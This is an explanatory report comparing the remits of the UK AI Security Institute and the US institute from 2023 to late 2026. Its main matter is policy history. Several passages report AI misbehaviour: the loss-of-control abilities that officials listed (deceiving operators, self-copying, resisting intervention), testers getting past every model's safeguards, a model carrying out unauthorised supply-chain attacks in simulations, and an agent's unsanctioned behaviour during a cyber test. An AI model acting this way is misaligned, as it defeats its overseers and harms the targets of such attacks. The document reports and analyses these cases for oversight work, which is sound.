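# What government AI safety bodies cover: the UK institute's remit and the US approach compared

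## What a remit is, and which bodies are being compared

AI safety institutes are government bodies that study what artificial intelligence systems can do and what harm may result. The United Kingdom and the United States each announced one in November 2023, and other governments followed. Both institutes test AI systems from private companies and advise the rest of government on what they find.

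A government that founds an AI safety body must decide whether it should study only weapons and cyberattacks, or also mental health, fraud, discrimination and surveillance. These harms have little in common. Someone could use a chatbot to work out how to make a nerve agent, or to write a thousand convincing scam letters. A teenager may come to depend on one for company. A police force may run the faces of a football crowd through an AI system, and an employer may use one to sift job applications and later find that it marked women down. Chemists can study the nerve agent but will be little help with the job applications. Some of these harms are also already the responsibility of another agency, such as a data protection or consumer protection regulator.

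The government's answer is a large part of the body's remit, which is what the body has instructions to work on. A remit involves four choices:

- Which systems the body studies. In the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the British founding paper, ministers chose the most advanced AI.
- Which harms it looks for. On the US institute's own web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the examples are cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.
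- Which tasks it performs, such as testing, research, writing standards or enforcing rules. The US institute, for instance, helps companies develop voluntary standards.
- Which powers it has. A regulator can usually punish a company that breaks the rules, and the UK institute cannot.

### Systems and harms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, the kind that can write software, summarise a contract and explain chemistry. The UK government acknowledged in 2023 that people disagree about the term, and settled on "the cutting edge of technological advancement in AI". This boundary moves as models improve. A frontier model from 2023 is unremarkable by late 2026, but people may still use it, and any harm it does, in hiring for example, can continue after better models come out. British ministers also included narrow systems, which do one specific task, where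 the potential for harm is high. A program that designs proteins might qualify. They included both open-source systems and those that companies keep behind access controls.

The harms fall into three broad groups. Misuse is harm done by people who use an AI system as a tool, for example in a cyberattack. The relevant measure is how much the system helps, since a determined attacker may manage without it. Loss of control is harm from an AI system that acts against its operators' intentions in ways they cannot correct. The British paper lists three abilities of a system that could lead to it: deceiving human operators, copying itself without help, and adapting when people try to intervene. Societal harms come from the ordinary use of AI and include discrimination, emotional dependence, loss of privacy and the spread of false information.

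In 2023 loss of control was the most disputed of the three. Michelle Donelan, then the British technology secretary, wrote in her foreword that some AI risks were already harming people while the existence of others was "more contentious and polarising". That now seems dated, because by November 2026 the Associated Press, in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), described growing public anxiety over reports of out-of-control AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own.

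The groups have no sharp boundaries, and officials in the two countries have divided them differently. Fraud fits most naturally under misuse, since a criminal who clones a voice to empty a pensioner's bank account is misusing a tool. Yet President Biden's October 2023 *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* lists fraud first among its "societal harms", before discrimination, bias and disinformation. Persuasion is even harder to place. The British founding paper lists it twice, once among the abilities that hostile users might exploit and once among the effects of AI on society. Counting headings to see which country has the wider remit therefore gives an answer that depends partly on how each country classifies the same risks.

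### Tasks and powers

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. To measure an ability, testers might give the system increasingly difficult hacking exercises and record how far it gets. To measure safeguards, they try to talk the system into giving help that its makers trained it to refuse. Some studies measure uplift, which is how much more successful people who can use the system are at a task than people who cannot. In November 2026, the US institute asked for public comment on draft guidance about measuring uplift, in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

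A test can prove that a system has a dangerous ability, but failing to find one may only mean that the testers asked badly. The UK government knew this when it founded its institute. It listed evaluators' tendency to underestimate systems as a possible research project, and it ruled out using evaluations to declare any system safe.

The UK institute began with three tasks: testing, basic research on AI safety, and sharing information between government, companies, universities and the public. The institute "is not a regulator", in the government's words, and is not responsible for decisions to release models, so it cannot stop a company from releasing a model that does badly in its tests.

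Statutory powers are powers that a legislature grants by passing a law. Parliament or Congress could, for example, oblige companies to hand over their models for testing. Both institutes have instead relied on voluntary cooperation. The British institute started from a pledge by leading AI companies to give the government priority access to their systems, and the American one makes voluntary agreements with developers.

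The four choices also constrain one another. Emotional dependence on a chatbot, for example, grows over weeks of conversation, so a test before release will mostly miss it. The UK government therefore expected to study societal harms partly after release, using usage data and incident reports. But the companies hold the usage data, and a body that can't get it can't do much about emotional dependence, even if its remit covers the problem. Chemical weapons risks are easier to test for before release, because a tester with the right expertise and early access to the model can ask it the dangerous questions.

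### Names and dates

The two institutes have had five names between them in three years.

- April 2023: the British prime minister and technology secretary announce the Frontier AI Taskforce, a research team inside government.
- November 2023: the Taskforce becomes the AI Safety Institute.
- November 2023: the Biden administration announces the US AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and standards.
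- February 2025: the UK institute becomes the AI Security Institute. Its initials, AISI, stay the same.
- June 2025: the US institute becomes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).
- By 12 October 2026, and probably after 29 September: the US institute becomes the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

"The UK institute" and "the US institute" are safer labels than any of these.

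The exact day of the latest American change is uncertain. Its authority is probably the executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), which President Trump signed on 29 September 2026. It is Executive Order 14434, according to *What is Super Intelligence?* (Friesen, 2024), a NASA page that has since been updated. Trump told every executive department and agency to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The instruction covers letters, websites, reports and policy documents, according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026).

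NIST had retitled its general page on AI *Super intelligence* (2017) by the day after the order. The institute's new name was in use by 12 October, when it appeared in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). On 8 November the Associated Press was still telling readers that the centre had gone by its old name "until recently".

The order does not account for the whole change, though. Swapping the words alone would have produced a Center for SI Standards and Innovation, but the actual name puts innovation ahead of standards and adds "Advancing". Somebody presumably decided that separately, but no dated public notice of the decision has surfaced.

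The US institute's new name does not currently change which systems it may study. In the technology industry, "superintelligence" usually means machines cleverer than any human being, but Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* that the order uses "Super Intelligence" for whatever American law already defines as AI. That definition covers any "machine-based system" that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of goals that people have set, which would include a spam filter. The two terms may later differ in meaning, because Trump also gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a definition for Congress.

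The British name can also mislead, because the AI Security Institute studies much more than "AI security" as the UK government used the term in 2023. The government then used it to mean protecting AI systems from attackers, and used "AI safety" to mean preventing harms of almost every kind, including psychological, social and economic ones. The institute also studies whether AI systems behave as their makers intend and how they might be used to sway people's views.

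### Institutes and governments

Each institute does only part of its country's work on AI. The UK institute is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. When the Taskforce became the institute, the department kept two of the Taskforce's jobs, finding uses for AI in public services and building up Britain's own AI capabilities. The institute was to supply information to a separate team in the department, the Central AI Risk Function. It was also meant to inform, but not replace, the work of the country's existing regulators outside the department.

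The spread of AI work across government is easier to see in the United States, because presidents have set much of it down in executive orders. Biden's order of October 2023, which runs to 36 pages in the Federal Register (*Executive Order 14110*, 2023), gave AI tasks to many federal agencies. Trump revoked it in January 2025. On 2 June 2026 he signed Executive Order 14409, which directs agencies to strengthen federal infrastructure against AI-enabled risks and to work with companies on AI security, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

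We can therefore compare one institute with another, or one institute with everything a government does about AI, and the two comparisons give different answers. Suppose the US institute has nobody working on discrimination in hiring, while another federal agency takes employers to court over it. The United States would look negligent or diligent depending on which body we considered. The date of the comparison matters nearly as much, because instructions that an agency had in 2024 may have been withdrawn by the spring of 2025.

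The familiar contrast between a narrow British approach and a broad American one rests on the second kind of comparison. It sets the UK institute, a single research body without legal powers, beside Executive Order 14110, which gave instructions to a whole government. The two are easy to pair because they appeared within days of each other, but a comparison of governments also has to include Britain's regulators, which this one leaves out.

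Comparing remits is also difficult because a remit is a statement of intent. The UK government wrote in 2023 that early evaluations would "likely" cover its four areas of interest. A listed subject may have few or no people working on it, and another agency may be handling an unlisted subject well.

Subject to those cautions, the UK looks narrow and the US broad when the UK institute is compared with the whole US government programme of 2023 and 2024. The difference between the two institutes is much smaller, and since 2025 it has partly reversed. The UK's AI Security Institute lists human influence and the resilience of society among its research areas. NIST gives the US institute no task like societal resilience, and mentions influence only where it comes from a foreign adversary's systems.

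## The UK position: one research body for the gravest risks

British ministers from both main parties have defended the UK institute on similar grounds. They argue that a government can run some tests that nobody else can, so it should put its scientists on those and leave other problems with AI to the people already working on them. Oliver Ilott and Jade Leung, then the institute's director and chief technology officer, wrote in their November 2024 review, *Our First Year*, that it focused on "the gravest of risks which are the sober responsibility of governments". Ministers have agreed less about which risks those are.

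### The case for a specialist body

To test whether a chatbot can help somebody make a nerve agent, the tester has to know which steps defeat amateurs and whether the chatbot's way round them would work. States keep that information secret, so a university group could record that the chatbot had answered and still not know whether the answer was dangerous. The UK government concluded in 2023 that only governments can run evaluations on national security matters, and it planned to draw on specialists from the defence and national security community. Testing for bias needs no security clearance, so anyone can send a chatbot the same CV under a man's name and a woman's, compare the replies and publish the result.

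Rishi Sunak, the Conservative prime minister who founded the institute, made the same point about national security a week before it opened. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) also said the country should not rely on AI companies "marking their own homework", because nobody else was testing their systems for safety and the companies had incentives to build the best models quickest. His government's founding paper added that developers' safety research had no common standard of quality and that outsiders could not verify the results of tests that companies ran in-house.

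These two arguments support different parts of the remit. Secrecy is a strong reason for a government to test for weapons risks itself, but a weak reason for it to study loss of control, since researchers don't need state secrets to find out whether a model deceives its operators. The case for government research on loss of control rests instead on independence from the companies and early access to their models. But independence would be just as good a reason to test unreleased models for bias.

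The government limited the institute's remit mainly to avoid duplication. Ministers wanted it to work with existing organisations and concentrate on research that others could not or would not do. Britain already had many people working on societal harms. In that field, the institute would build on the work of groups listed in its founding paper, including the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI. By contrast, only a few private organisations were evaluating the most advanced systems.

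Ministers also kept the institute out of decisions about products. Sunak did not want to rush regulation because he doubted that anyone could write sensible laws for a technology they did not yet understand. The institute would study the technology, and others would decide how to act on its findings. A company has less to fear from a tester that cannot ban its product. This is useful because the institute depends on companies' goodwill for access to their models, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*.

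The institute's mission, according to its founding paper, is to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. A body with that mission will tend to look at what the next model may be able to do. Biased hiring software was already a familiar problem by 2023, so another case would not have surprised the government.

### Four areas to test

Given all this, the remit of November 2023 was broader than one might expect. Ministers listed four areas for early evaluations:

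- Dual-use capabilities, which are abilities that serve honest users and attackers alike. The examples were cyber-crime, biology and chemistry, persuasion, large disinformation campaigns and getting hold of weapons.
- Societal impacts. Ministers named psychological effects, privacy harms, manipulation and persuasion, biased outputs and reasoning, effects on democracy and trust in institutions, and systemic discrimination.
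- System safety and security. Ministers worried about weak safeguards and about poorly protected weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that a thief could copy.
- Loss of control. Besides deception and self-copying, ministers thought the institute might track whether people could use AI systems to create more powerful ones.

The entry on societal impacts covers most of the everyday harms that people argue about. Current systems were already causing some of them, and ministers expected the harm to increase as AI spread.

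Possible research projects included techniques for finding bias in training data and methods for reducing "filter bubble effects", in which a personalised assistant shows people mostly what they already agree with. Ministers also thought the institute might help set up a way for academics and the public to report harm from AI products already in use. They expected the list of areas to grow.

In 2023, the institute could study a wide range of harms, but it had no powers and concentrated on the most advanced AI systems. An employer's ageing CV-sorting program would have fallen outside its remit unless somebody judged its potential for harm to be high.

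### The renaming of February 2025

Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government that replaced Sunak's, renamed the institute on 14 February 2025 in a speech at the Munich Security Conference. Ten days later he explained the change to Parliament in a written statement and a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science, innovation and technology committee.

Kyle (2025) told Onwurah that the new name better reflected a focus on "serious AI risks with security implications". His examples were chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not focus on "issues such as bias or freedom of speech".

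The two crimes were not among the four areas in the founding paper, though Sunak had mentioned both as dangers in his 2023 speech. Kyle set up a criminal misuse team to study crime and security issues jointly with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing. *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference* gives some of the background. Kyle said that attackers had stolen $25 million by using live deepfakes to imitate bank officials on a video call. He also said that reports of AI-generated child abuse images found by the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, had quadrupled in a year.

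Loss of control stayed in the remit. Kyle told Onwurah that the danger might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them, and in Munich he said losing control of advanced AI would be catastrophic. He also instructed the institute to take a leading role in testing open and closed models from any country.

He had several reasons for the change. The new name matched what most people would expect such a body to do. Businesses would adopt AI only if they trusted it, so security would help the economy grow. The evidence on dangerous abilities was also becoming more worrying. In 2024, models had performed at PhD level on sets of chemistry and biology questions for the first time, and testers could get past the safeguards of every model the institute had examined.

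Kyle left out bias because he thought judging it was a job for politicians. He told the Munich audience that the institute's staff were scientists and were not "deciding what counts as bias or discrimination". He had a point, since people disagree about what counts as fair treatment, whereas whether a model can help a novice to grow a pathogen is a factual question. But the 2023 paper asked the institute to investigate biased outputs, not to settle what is fair. A scientist can measure how differently a model treats men and women and leave the verdict to Parliament or the courts, just as the institute measures how much a model helps with weapons and leaves ministers to decide what to do about it. Kyle also ruled out freedom of speech, which had never been one of the institute's four areas.

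In the written statement *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) told Parliament that his department dealt with these issues "in other places", and named two. The first, the Fairness Innovation Challenge, supports the development of technical and social remedies for bias and discrimination. The second is the department's work on AI assurance, which means checking whether AI systems are trustworthy. Kyle described this work as making sure that the economy adopts AI safely and responsibly. Neither is an obvious substitute for a team that tests frontier models for bias before release, and neither has much to do with freedom of speech.

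It is also less clear now who is responsible for this work. In a House of Commons letter of 4 September, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Onwurah addressed the AI minister at the Cabinet Office and a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. At the end of November, the institute's website still placed it in the old Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

### Had the priorities changed?

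Kyle's written statement described the institute's security work as "the priorities they have always focussed on". In the UK government's press release for the Munich speech, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, he promised that the work "won't change". Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair since its founding, agreed that it had focused on security from the start.

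This is wrong as an account of what ministers set up in 2023. Sunak had announced a body that would explore "all the risks, from social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme. A week later, the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* (2023) used almost the same words and gave the analysis of training data for bias as an example of the institute's technical work. The founding paper included both biased outputs and systemic discrimination. The Independent's *Rebranded AI Security Institute to drop focus on bias and free speech* put Sunak's words next to Kyle's promise as soon as the news came out.

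The institute also did some work on bias. Under its old name, it released two case studies, on misuse and bias, according to a summary in the Inclusive Design Research Centre's *AI Safety Institute Approach to Evaluations*.

Kyle's claim is more accurate as a description of how the testers mostly spent their time. In February 2024 the AI Safety Institute still listed societal impacts, but its misuse work already concentrated on chemical and biological abilities and cyberattacks. The institute's first technical results came that May. Its *Fourth progress report* lists the subjects of those tests as cyber, chemistry and biology, safeguards, and autonomous systems, with nothing on society. By October 2024 the institute was explaining societal impacts through examples of psychological risks, such as whether a model can manipulate people's beliefs and whether its advice is safe, and did not include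 bias among them.

Bias seems to have faded from the institute's testing some months before Kyle ruled it out, but societal impacts as a whole remained part of the testing. Ilott and Leung included "impacts on society" among their sets of tests in November 2024, after a year in which the institute evaluated 16 models.

The AI Security Institute itself contradicted the claim that nothing had changed when it reported a shift to "a clearer, more focused remit" in its review of 2025. *UK changes AI ‘Safety’ to ‘Security’ Institute with new cybercrime, CSAM remit* (2025), an article from MLex, a news service for lawyers and regulators, described the renaming as giving the institute a broader role. Both descriptions are fair because the remit now includes crime and no longer includes bias.

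### The research agenda of May 2025

The first detailed list of subjects under the new name came out on 6 May 2025, a date recorded in techUK's *The UK’s AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025), from the technology industry's trade association. In the AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, officials explain how they choose. They consider whether a risk could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, whether the most advanced AI makes it particularly worse, and whether a government-backed research body is the best one to work on solutions. They settled on six areas:

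- Cyber misuse: people using AI to carry out or support attacks on computer systems.
- Dual-use science: misuse of systems that are very good at scientific work.
- Criminal misuse: AI that helps with a range of other crimes.
- Autonomous systems: AI that takes harmful action without meaningful human oversight, or misuse that escalates out of control.
- Societal resilience: risks that emerge as businesses and public services come to depend on AI.
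- Human influence: AI that manipulates, persuades or deceives people, or steers them without their noticing.

The criminal misuse team had already begun testing. With other parts of government, it wrote requests for technical help with crime, including one about how to embezzle from a company without alerting the auditors. Some requests were openly harmful, while others could have had an innocent purpose. The team reworded and repeated them to make a much larger set, put them to a variety of models, and had another AI model grade each reply as a refusal, an insubstantial answer or a substantial one. It acknowledged that the tests used only text and one question at a time, and that they measured whether a model would comply, not how much its answers would add to a criminal's abilities. The institute was still exploring child sexual abuse, which Kyle had emphasised in the renaming, as an "emerging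 area".

The last two areas on the list keep much of what ministers called societal impacts in 2023. In the area called human influence, researchers study one-sided emotional bonds with chatbots, and planned to find out whether people who take AI advice on health, relationships or careers end up better or worse off. In one experiment, people and chatbots play a text-chat game in which a detective tries to work out the gender of another player, who may have been told to lie. A chatbot can play either role, so the researchers can observe how well it deceives people and how well it reads them. They also hope to measure how well AI systems can manipulate people into giving up personal information. Almost nothing else on the agenda concerns privacy.

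The societal resilience team was new in 2025. It planned to track risks such as overreliance on AI, market disorder caused by AI agents reacting to one another, and threats to economic stability from changes in the labour market. It would focus on sectors where people may encounter AI that they cannot control or consent to. That could include police cameras or automated decisions about benefits, though the team did not list surveillance among the risks.

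The subjects that British officials named at each stage were these:

| Subject | Founding paper, November 2023 | Kyle, February 2025 | Research agenda, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological misuse | In | In | In |
| Cyberattacks | In | In | In |
| Loss of control | In | In | In |
| Fraud | Not listed | In | In, as part of criminal misuse |
| Child sexual abuse | Not listed | In | Exploratory |
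| Manipulation and persuasion | In | Not mentioned | In |
| Psychological effects | In | Not mentioned | In |
| Privacy | In | Not mentioned | Marginal |
| Disruption of the labour market | Not listed | Not mentioned | In |
| Bias and discrimination | In | Out | Not listed |
| Freedom of speech | Not listed | Out | Not listed |

The institute's own criteria do not obviously explain why its remit excludes bias. If labour market upheaval is severe and widespread enough to qualify, discrimination by a model that thousands of employers use might well be too. Officials could answer that other bodies are better placed to deal with discrimination, but other bodies also study the labour market. The exclusion looks more like a minister's decision than a result of applying the criteria.

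### The remit at the end of 2026

The May 2025 research agenda still appears to be the AI Security Institute's latest, and the institute's website linked to it at the end of November 2026. The "About" page gives a slightly different list of example research areas. Three of its seven entries (alignment, control and autonomy) concern AI that might act against its operators' wishes, and the list omits criminal misuse and dual-use science. Because these are only examples, the omissions don't show that either team has closed.

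Most of the AI Security Institute's recent published work concerns cyberattacks and control. In September 2026 it reported that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which reach victims through software or suppliers they trust, more often in simulations than OpenAI's earlier models did. The institute has also published an incident report on an agent's unsanctioned behaviour during one of its cyber tests. Its grants programme, described in *Our priority research areas*, funds outside research on AI systems that may attempt dangerous actions of their own accord.

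The AI Security Institute also continues to study how AI affects people. In June 2026, its human influence team released a test of whether AI systems disclose what they are when asked, covering five languages in both text and speech. In October, the institute's home page featured its study of how chatbots persuade people, published in *Science*, alongside a comparison of models' hacking abilities.

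Ministers have given the institute more to do, nearly all of it on security. According to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), it is working with the National Cyber Security Centre on how the country should respond to incidents involving AI agents. That goes beyond its 2023 remit of testing, research and information-sharing. On 29 November its directors sent the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). They believed, though with great uncertainty, that AI capabilities could outgrow people's ability to oversee and control them. They were also unsure whether AI might build more capable AI with no human involvement, which ministers had classed as a loss-of-control risk in 2023. Burnham read parts of the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day, and Byrne (2026) published the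 transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

Burnham's response gave the institute an international role. The institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami, and Burnham has offered its expertise to AI companies and other countries (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

The remit as written is therefore only moderately narrow. It leaves out bias and discrimination and has little on privacy, but it has room for emotional attachment to chatbots, bad medical advice and lost jobs. In practice it looks narrower, since most of the institute's recent published work and most of the new instructions from ministers concern cyberattacks and loss of control. Outsiders can't easily judge how much narrower, because the institute keeps the details of its dual-use science work out of the agenda, and the number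 of blog posts on a topic is a poor guide to how much time its researchers spend on it.

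## The US position in 2023 and 2024: many agencies and a narrower institute

While British ministers were building one specialist body, the Biden administration assigned AI work to much of the federal government and made its own institute a small part of the effort. The administration reasoned that AI can do harm in lending, hiring, health care, policing and weapons, and that existing agencies had the authority and expertise to deal with each.

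### The argument for breadth

Kamala Harris, then vice president, set out this position at the US embassy in London on 1 November 2023, the day before she joined Sunak's AI safety summit. She agreed that AI-enabled cyberattacks and bioweapons could endanger humanity. But she argued that AI could also pose an existential threat to individuals, such as an elderly man who loses his health plan because of a faulty algorithm, a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with deepfake photographs, or a young father in prison because of biased facial recognition. She concluded that AI safety had to cover "the full spectrum of AI risk", according to the White House transcript, *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2023).

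Consumer, labour and civil rights leaders gave Harris similar examples at a meeting in Washington. They described scams aimed at the elderly, a biased algorithm that kept women from getting job interviews, and automated trackers that pushed warehouse workers to skip breaks, according to the White House's *Readout of Vice President Harris's Meeting*.

These examples show that everyday harms can ruin people's lives, but they don't help a government decide how to split a limited budget between wrongful arrests and a possible pandemic, and Harris did not try to rank the two in her speech. Her stronger, practical argument was that existing privacy and consumer protection laws already applied to AI companies. Similarly, a landlord who turns tenants away because of their race breaks the law whether a clerk or a computer program screened them, and the federal housing department has long experience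 with such cases. A new AI institute would have to learn housing law, lending law and medicine from scratch.

The US reasoning was close to the British argument against duplicating other people's work. Both governments thought that housing specialists should handle discrimination in housing. Biden, however, set out the whole division of labour in one document and gave most of the agencies deadlines.

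### How Biden divided the work

That document was Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on 30 October 2023. It directed more than 50 federal bodies to take more than 100 specific actions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress* (2024). The examples below come from the order's official text, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023).

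| Area | Who had the task | One duty | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Department of Energy | Build tools to test whether AI systems can produce nuclear, biological or chemical threats | 270 days |
| Workers | Department of Labor | Publish best practices for employers on job losses, working conditions and the data they collect about staff | 180 days |
| Civil rights | Attorney General | Report on AI in criminal justice, including bail, sentencing and police surveillance | 365 days |
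| Housing | Department of Housing and Urban Development | Issue guidance on tenant-screening systems that may break fair housing law | 180 days |
| Patients | Department of Health and Human Services | Set up a programme to identify and record clinical errors caused by AI | 365 days |
| Consumers | Independent regulators | Consider using their existing powers against fraud, discrimination and threats to privacy | None |
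| Privacy | Office of Management and Budget (OMB) | Identify the personal data that agencies buy, including from data brokers | None |

Most of these duties were to write reports, plans or guidance. A president can instruct his own departments, but he needs a law from Congress to impose new obligations on private companies. Some of the guidance still dealt with concrete problems. The Department of Labor, for instance, had to make clear that employers who monitor staff with AI must still pay them for all the hours they work.

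A few instructions had more force. Agencies that fund life sciences research had to require grant recipients to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that follow a federal screening framework. Biden also told OMB, the White House office that oversees federal agencies, to set minimum safeguards for government AI that affects people's rights or safety. These could include telling people that an agency was using AI, checking for discrimination, and letting people appeal adverse decisions to a human. OMB issued its rules in March 2024, while government use of AI was growing quickly. Agencies reported over 1,700 uses by the end of that year, up from 757 a year earlier, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Ends Biden-Era AI Executive Order*.

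The programme was weakest on consumer protection. Biden's order excluded independent regulators, which Congress had set up to work at some distance from the president, from its definition of "agency". They include the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which covers lending. The order only "encouraged" them to act. It therefore required the housing department to issue guidance on tenant screening but let the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau decide whether to do the same. Harris's case depended on agencies using powers they already had, but the president could do little more than ask the regulators responsible for fraud and lending to use theirs.

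Despite its length, the order also did little to limit surveillance. It required the Attorney General to study police surveillance and recommend safeguards and limits, but it set no limits for police forces itself. OMB's review of purchased data excluded data that agencies bought for national security.

### The duty to report large models

Biden's most direct demand on AI companies concerned security. His executive order gave the Commerce Secretary 90 days to start requiring reports from any company that was developing, or intended to develop, a "dual-use foundation model", meaning a large general-purpose model that was very good at tasks posing a serious risk to security, or that someone could easily modify to be good at them. The order gave three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and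 evading human control through deception. The third example meant that the American programme covered loss of control from the start.

Companies had to report three kinds of information:

- their plans for training such models, and how they protected the training from interference;
- who held the finished model's weights, and how the company guarded them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws.

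It is hard to know before training whether a model will be dangerous, so the administration used computing power as a rough indicator. Until the Commerce Department wrote its own criteria, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (a hundred trillion trillion single calculations, such as multiplications). For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower.

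Owners of computing clusters also had to report them if they had a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second and met a minimum network speed. A cluster running at that rate would reach the reporting threshold for models in about twelve days.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) acknowledged in the Federal Register (2024) that the threshold for models was above "all or virtually all models in use". It estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters. The administration wanted early notice of the next generation of models.

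The government needed a statute to make companies answer, and it used the Defense Production Act of 1950. This law lets the president demand information from companies to study whether American industry can support the national defence. An earlier executive order had delegated this power to the Commerce Department, which passed it on to BIS, and the bureau was already using it to survey important industries. BIS ran the reporting because it held this legal authority. The US institute was in the same department and worked closely with BIS, but had no such authority.

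BIS had to justify the reports on defence grounds. It argued that manufacturers were already building AI into aircraft, satellites and security software, so the government had to know whether the best models would be available, reliable and safe from attack. It said the government also needed to know what enemies might do with them. That is a reasonable argument for asking about weapons and cyberattacks, but it would be much harder to use the same law to make a company report how its model treats women who apply for jobs. The part of Biden's programme that could compel AI developers therefore mainly covered the same security risks that British testers were concentrating on.

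The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent a compulsory survey to AI companies on 26 January 2024, and in September it proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports. Companies with activities to report would have had 30 days to answer the bureau's questions. BIS estimated that complying would take all the companies a combined 5,000 hours a year. According to *Trump's Week One Actions on AI, What's Affected, and What Comes Next*, some Republicans in Congress objected that this was a misuse of the Defense Production Act, and the Biden administration left office without issuing a final rule. The paper was published by Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that supported the US institute.

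### What the US institute was for

Harris announced the US institute in her London speech, two days after Biden signed the order. The Commerce Department set it up inside NIST under powers the department already had, not under the order. The institute then helped with work that Biden had assigned to NIST, including guidelines for red-team testing and ways to measure harmful abilities, especially in cybersecurity and biosecurity.

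At first the institute described its scope broadly. The strategic vision that Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo released on 21 May 2024 covered risks to "national security, public safety, and individual rights", according to the American National Standards Institute's summary, *Commerce Department Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* (2024). The institute aimed to advance the science of AI safety, spread good practice and support coordination between the organisations involved. To do this it would test advanced models, write guidelines and do research, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*.

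Two months later the institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, described a narrower job in *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024), an interview at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Kelly, who had helped lead work on the executive order at the White House, divided the order into three parts. One encouraged innovation. Another covered how people apply AI, for example in deciding who gets a loan or a job, where "existing regulators" had the authority to act. Her institute dealt with the third, the frontier models underneath these applications. Because these models were new and changing fast, she wanted a body that could move quickly and was not a regulator.

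She said the institute would look at any model with a substantial increase in capabilities, whether or not it met the 10^26 threshold. Her reasons were that most models on the market had used around 10^25 operations and that some smaller ones were improving in surprising ways.

Kelly's examples of risks were mostly about security. The institute had just published draft guidance to help developers prevent deliberate misuse, with seven objectives and 21 recommended practices. She said the guidance addressed cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and synthetic content depicting events that never happened. Only the last of these has much to do with individual rights. In January 2025, when it had about 30 employees, Bloomberg Law's *Role of AI Safety Institute Uncertain After Trump Repeals EO* described the institute's primary focus as risks to public safety and national security.

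Kelly's division makes sense when the harm comes from how somebody uses a model. If a bank refuses loans unfairly, its regulator knows the lending rules and can examine the bank's records. The division works less well when the fault is in the model itself. If thousands of employers sift applications with products built on the same biased model, a regulator may discover the problem one employer at a time, after applicants have already been unfairly rejected. The institute was better placed to find such a fault before release. Biden's order would have allowed it to test for bias, since the order listed "discriminatory outputs" among the flaws red teams should look for. But Kelly did not mention testing for bias in the interview.

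### How far the two institutes overlapped

By then the British and American institutes had agreed to work together under a memorandum of understanding, which Raimondo and Donelan, the British technology secretary, signed on 1 April 2024. The institutes planned to develop a shared approach to evaluations and run at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model. They would also collaborate on research, explore staff exchanges and share information across all their activities, according to the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024).

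In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*, Raimondo said the partnership would speed up both institutes' work on risks "to our national security or to our broader society". The British summary is more specific about systems than about harms, as it mentions frontier AI several times but does not mention weapons or discrimination.

When asked in July how the agreement was going, Kelly said "so far so good". Her institute had been able to draw on British work to avoid "reinventing the wheel". This work included the UK's sets of evaluations, many of which were freely available through Inspect, the UK institute's testing software. Her interviewer, Gregory Allen, put the British budget at £50 million a year and said the UK institute already had dozens of technical staff.

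Kelly would have had less use for British tests if the two institutes had been studying different things. Their work in 2024 was in fact very similar:

| | UK institute in 2024 | US institute in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | The most advanced models, and some narrow systems with high potential for harm | Frontier models, including smaller ones with new abilities |
| Tasks | Testing, research, sharing information | Testing, research, guidance for developers |
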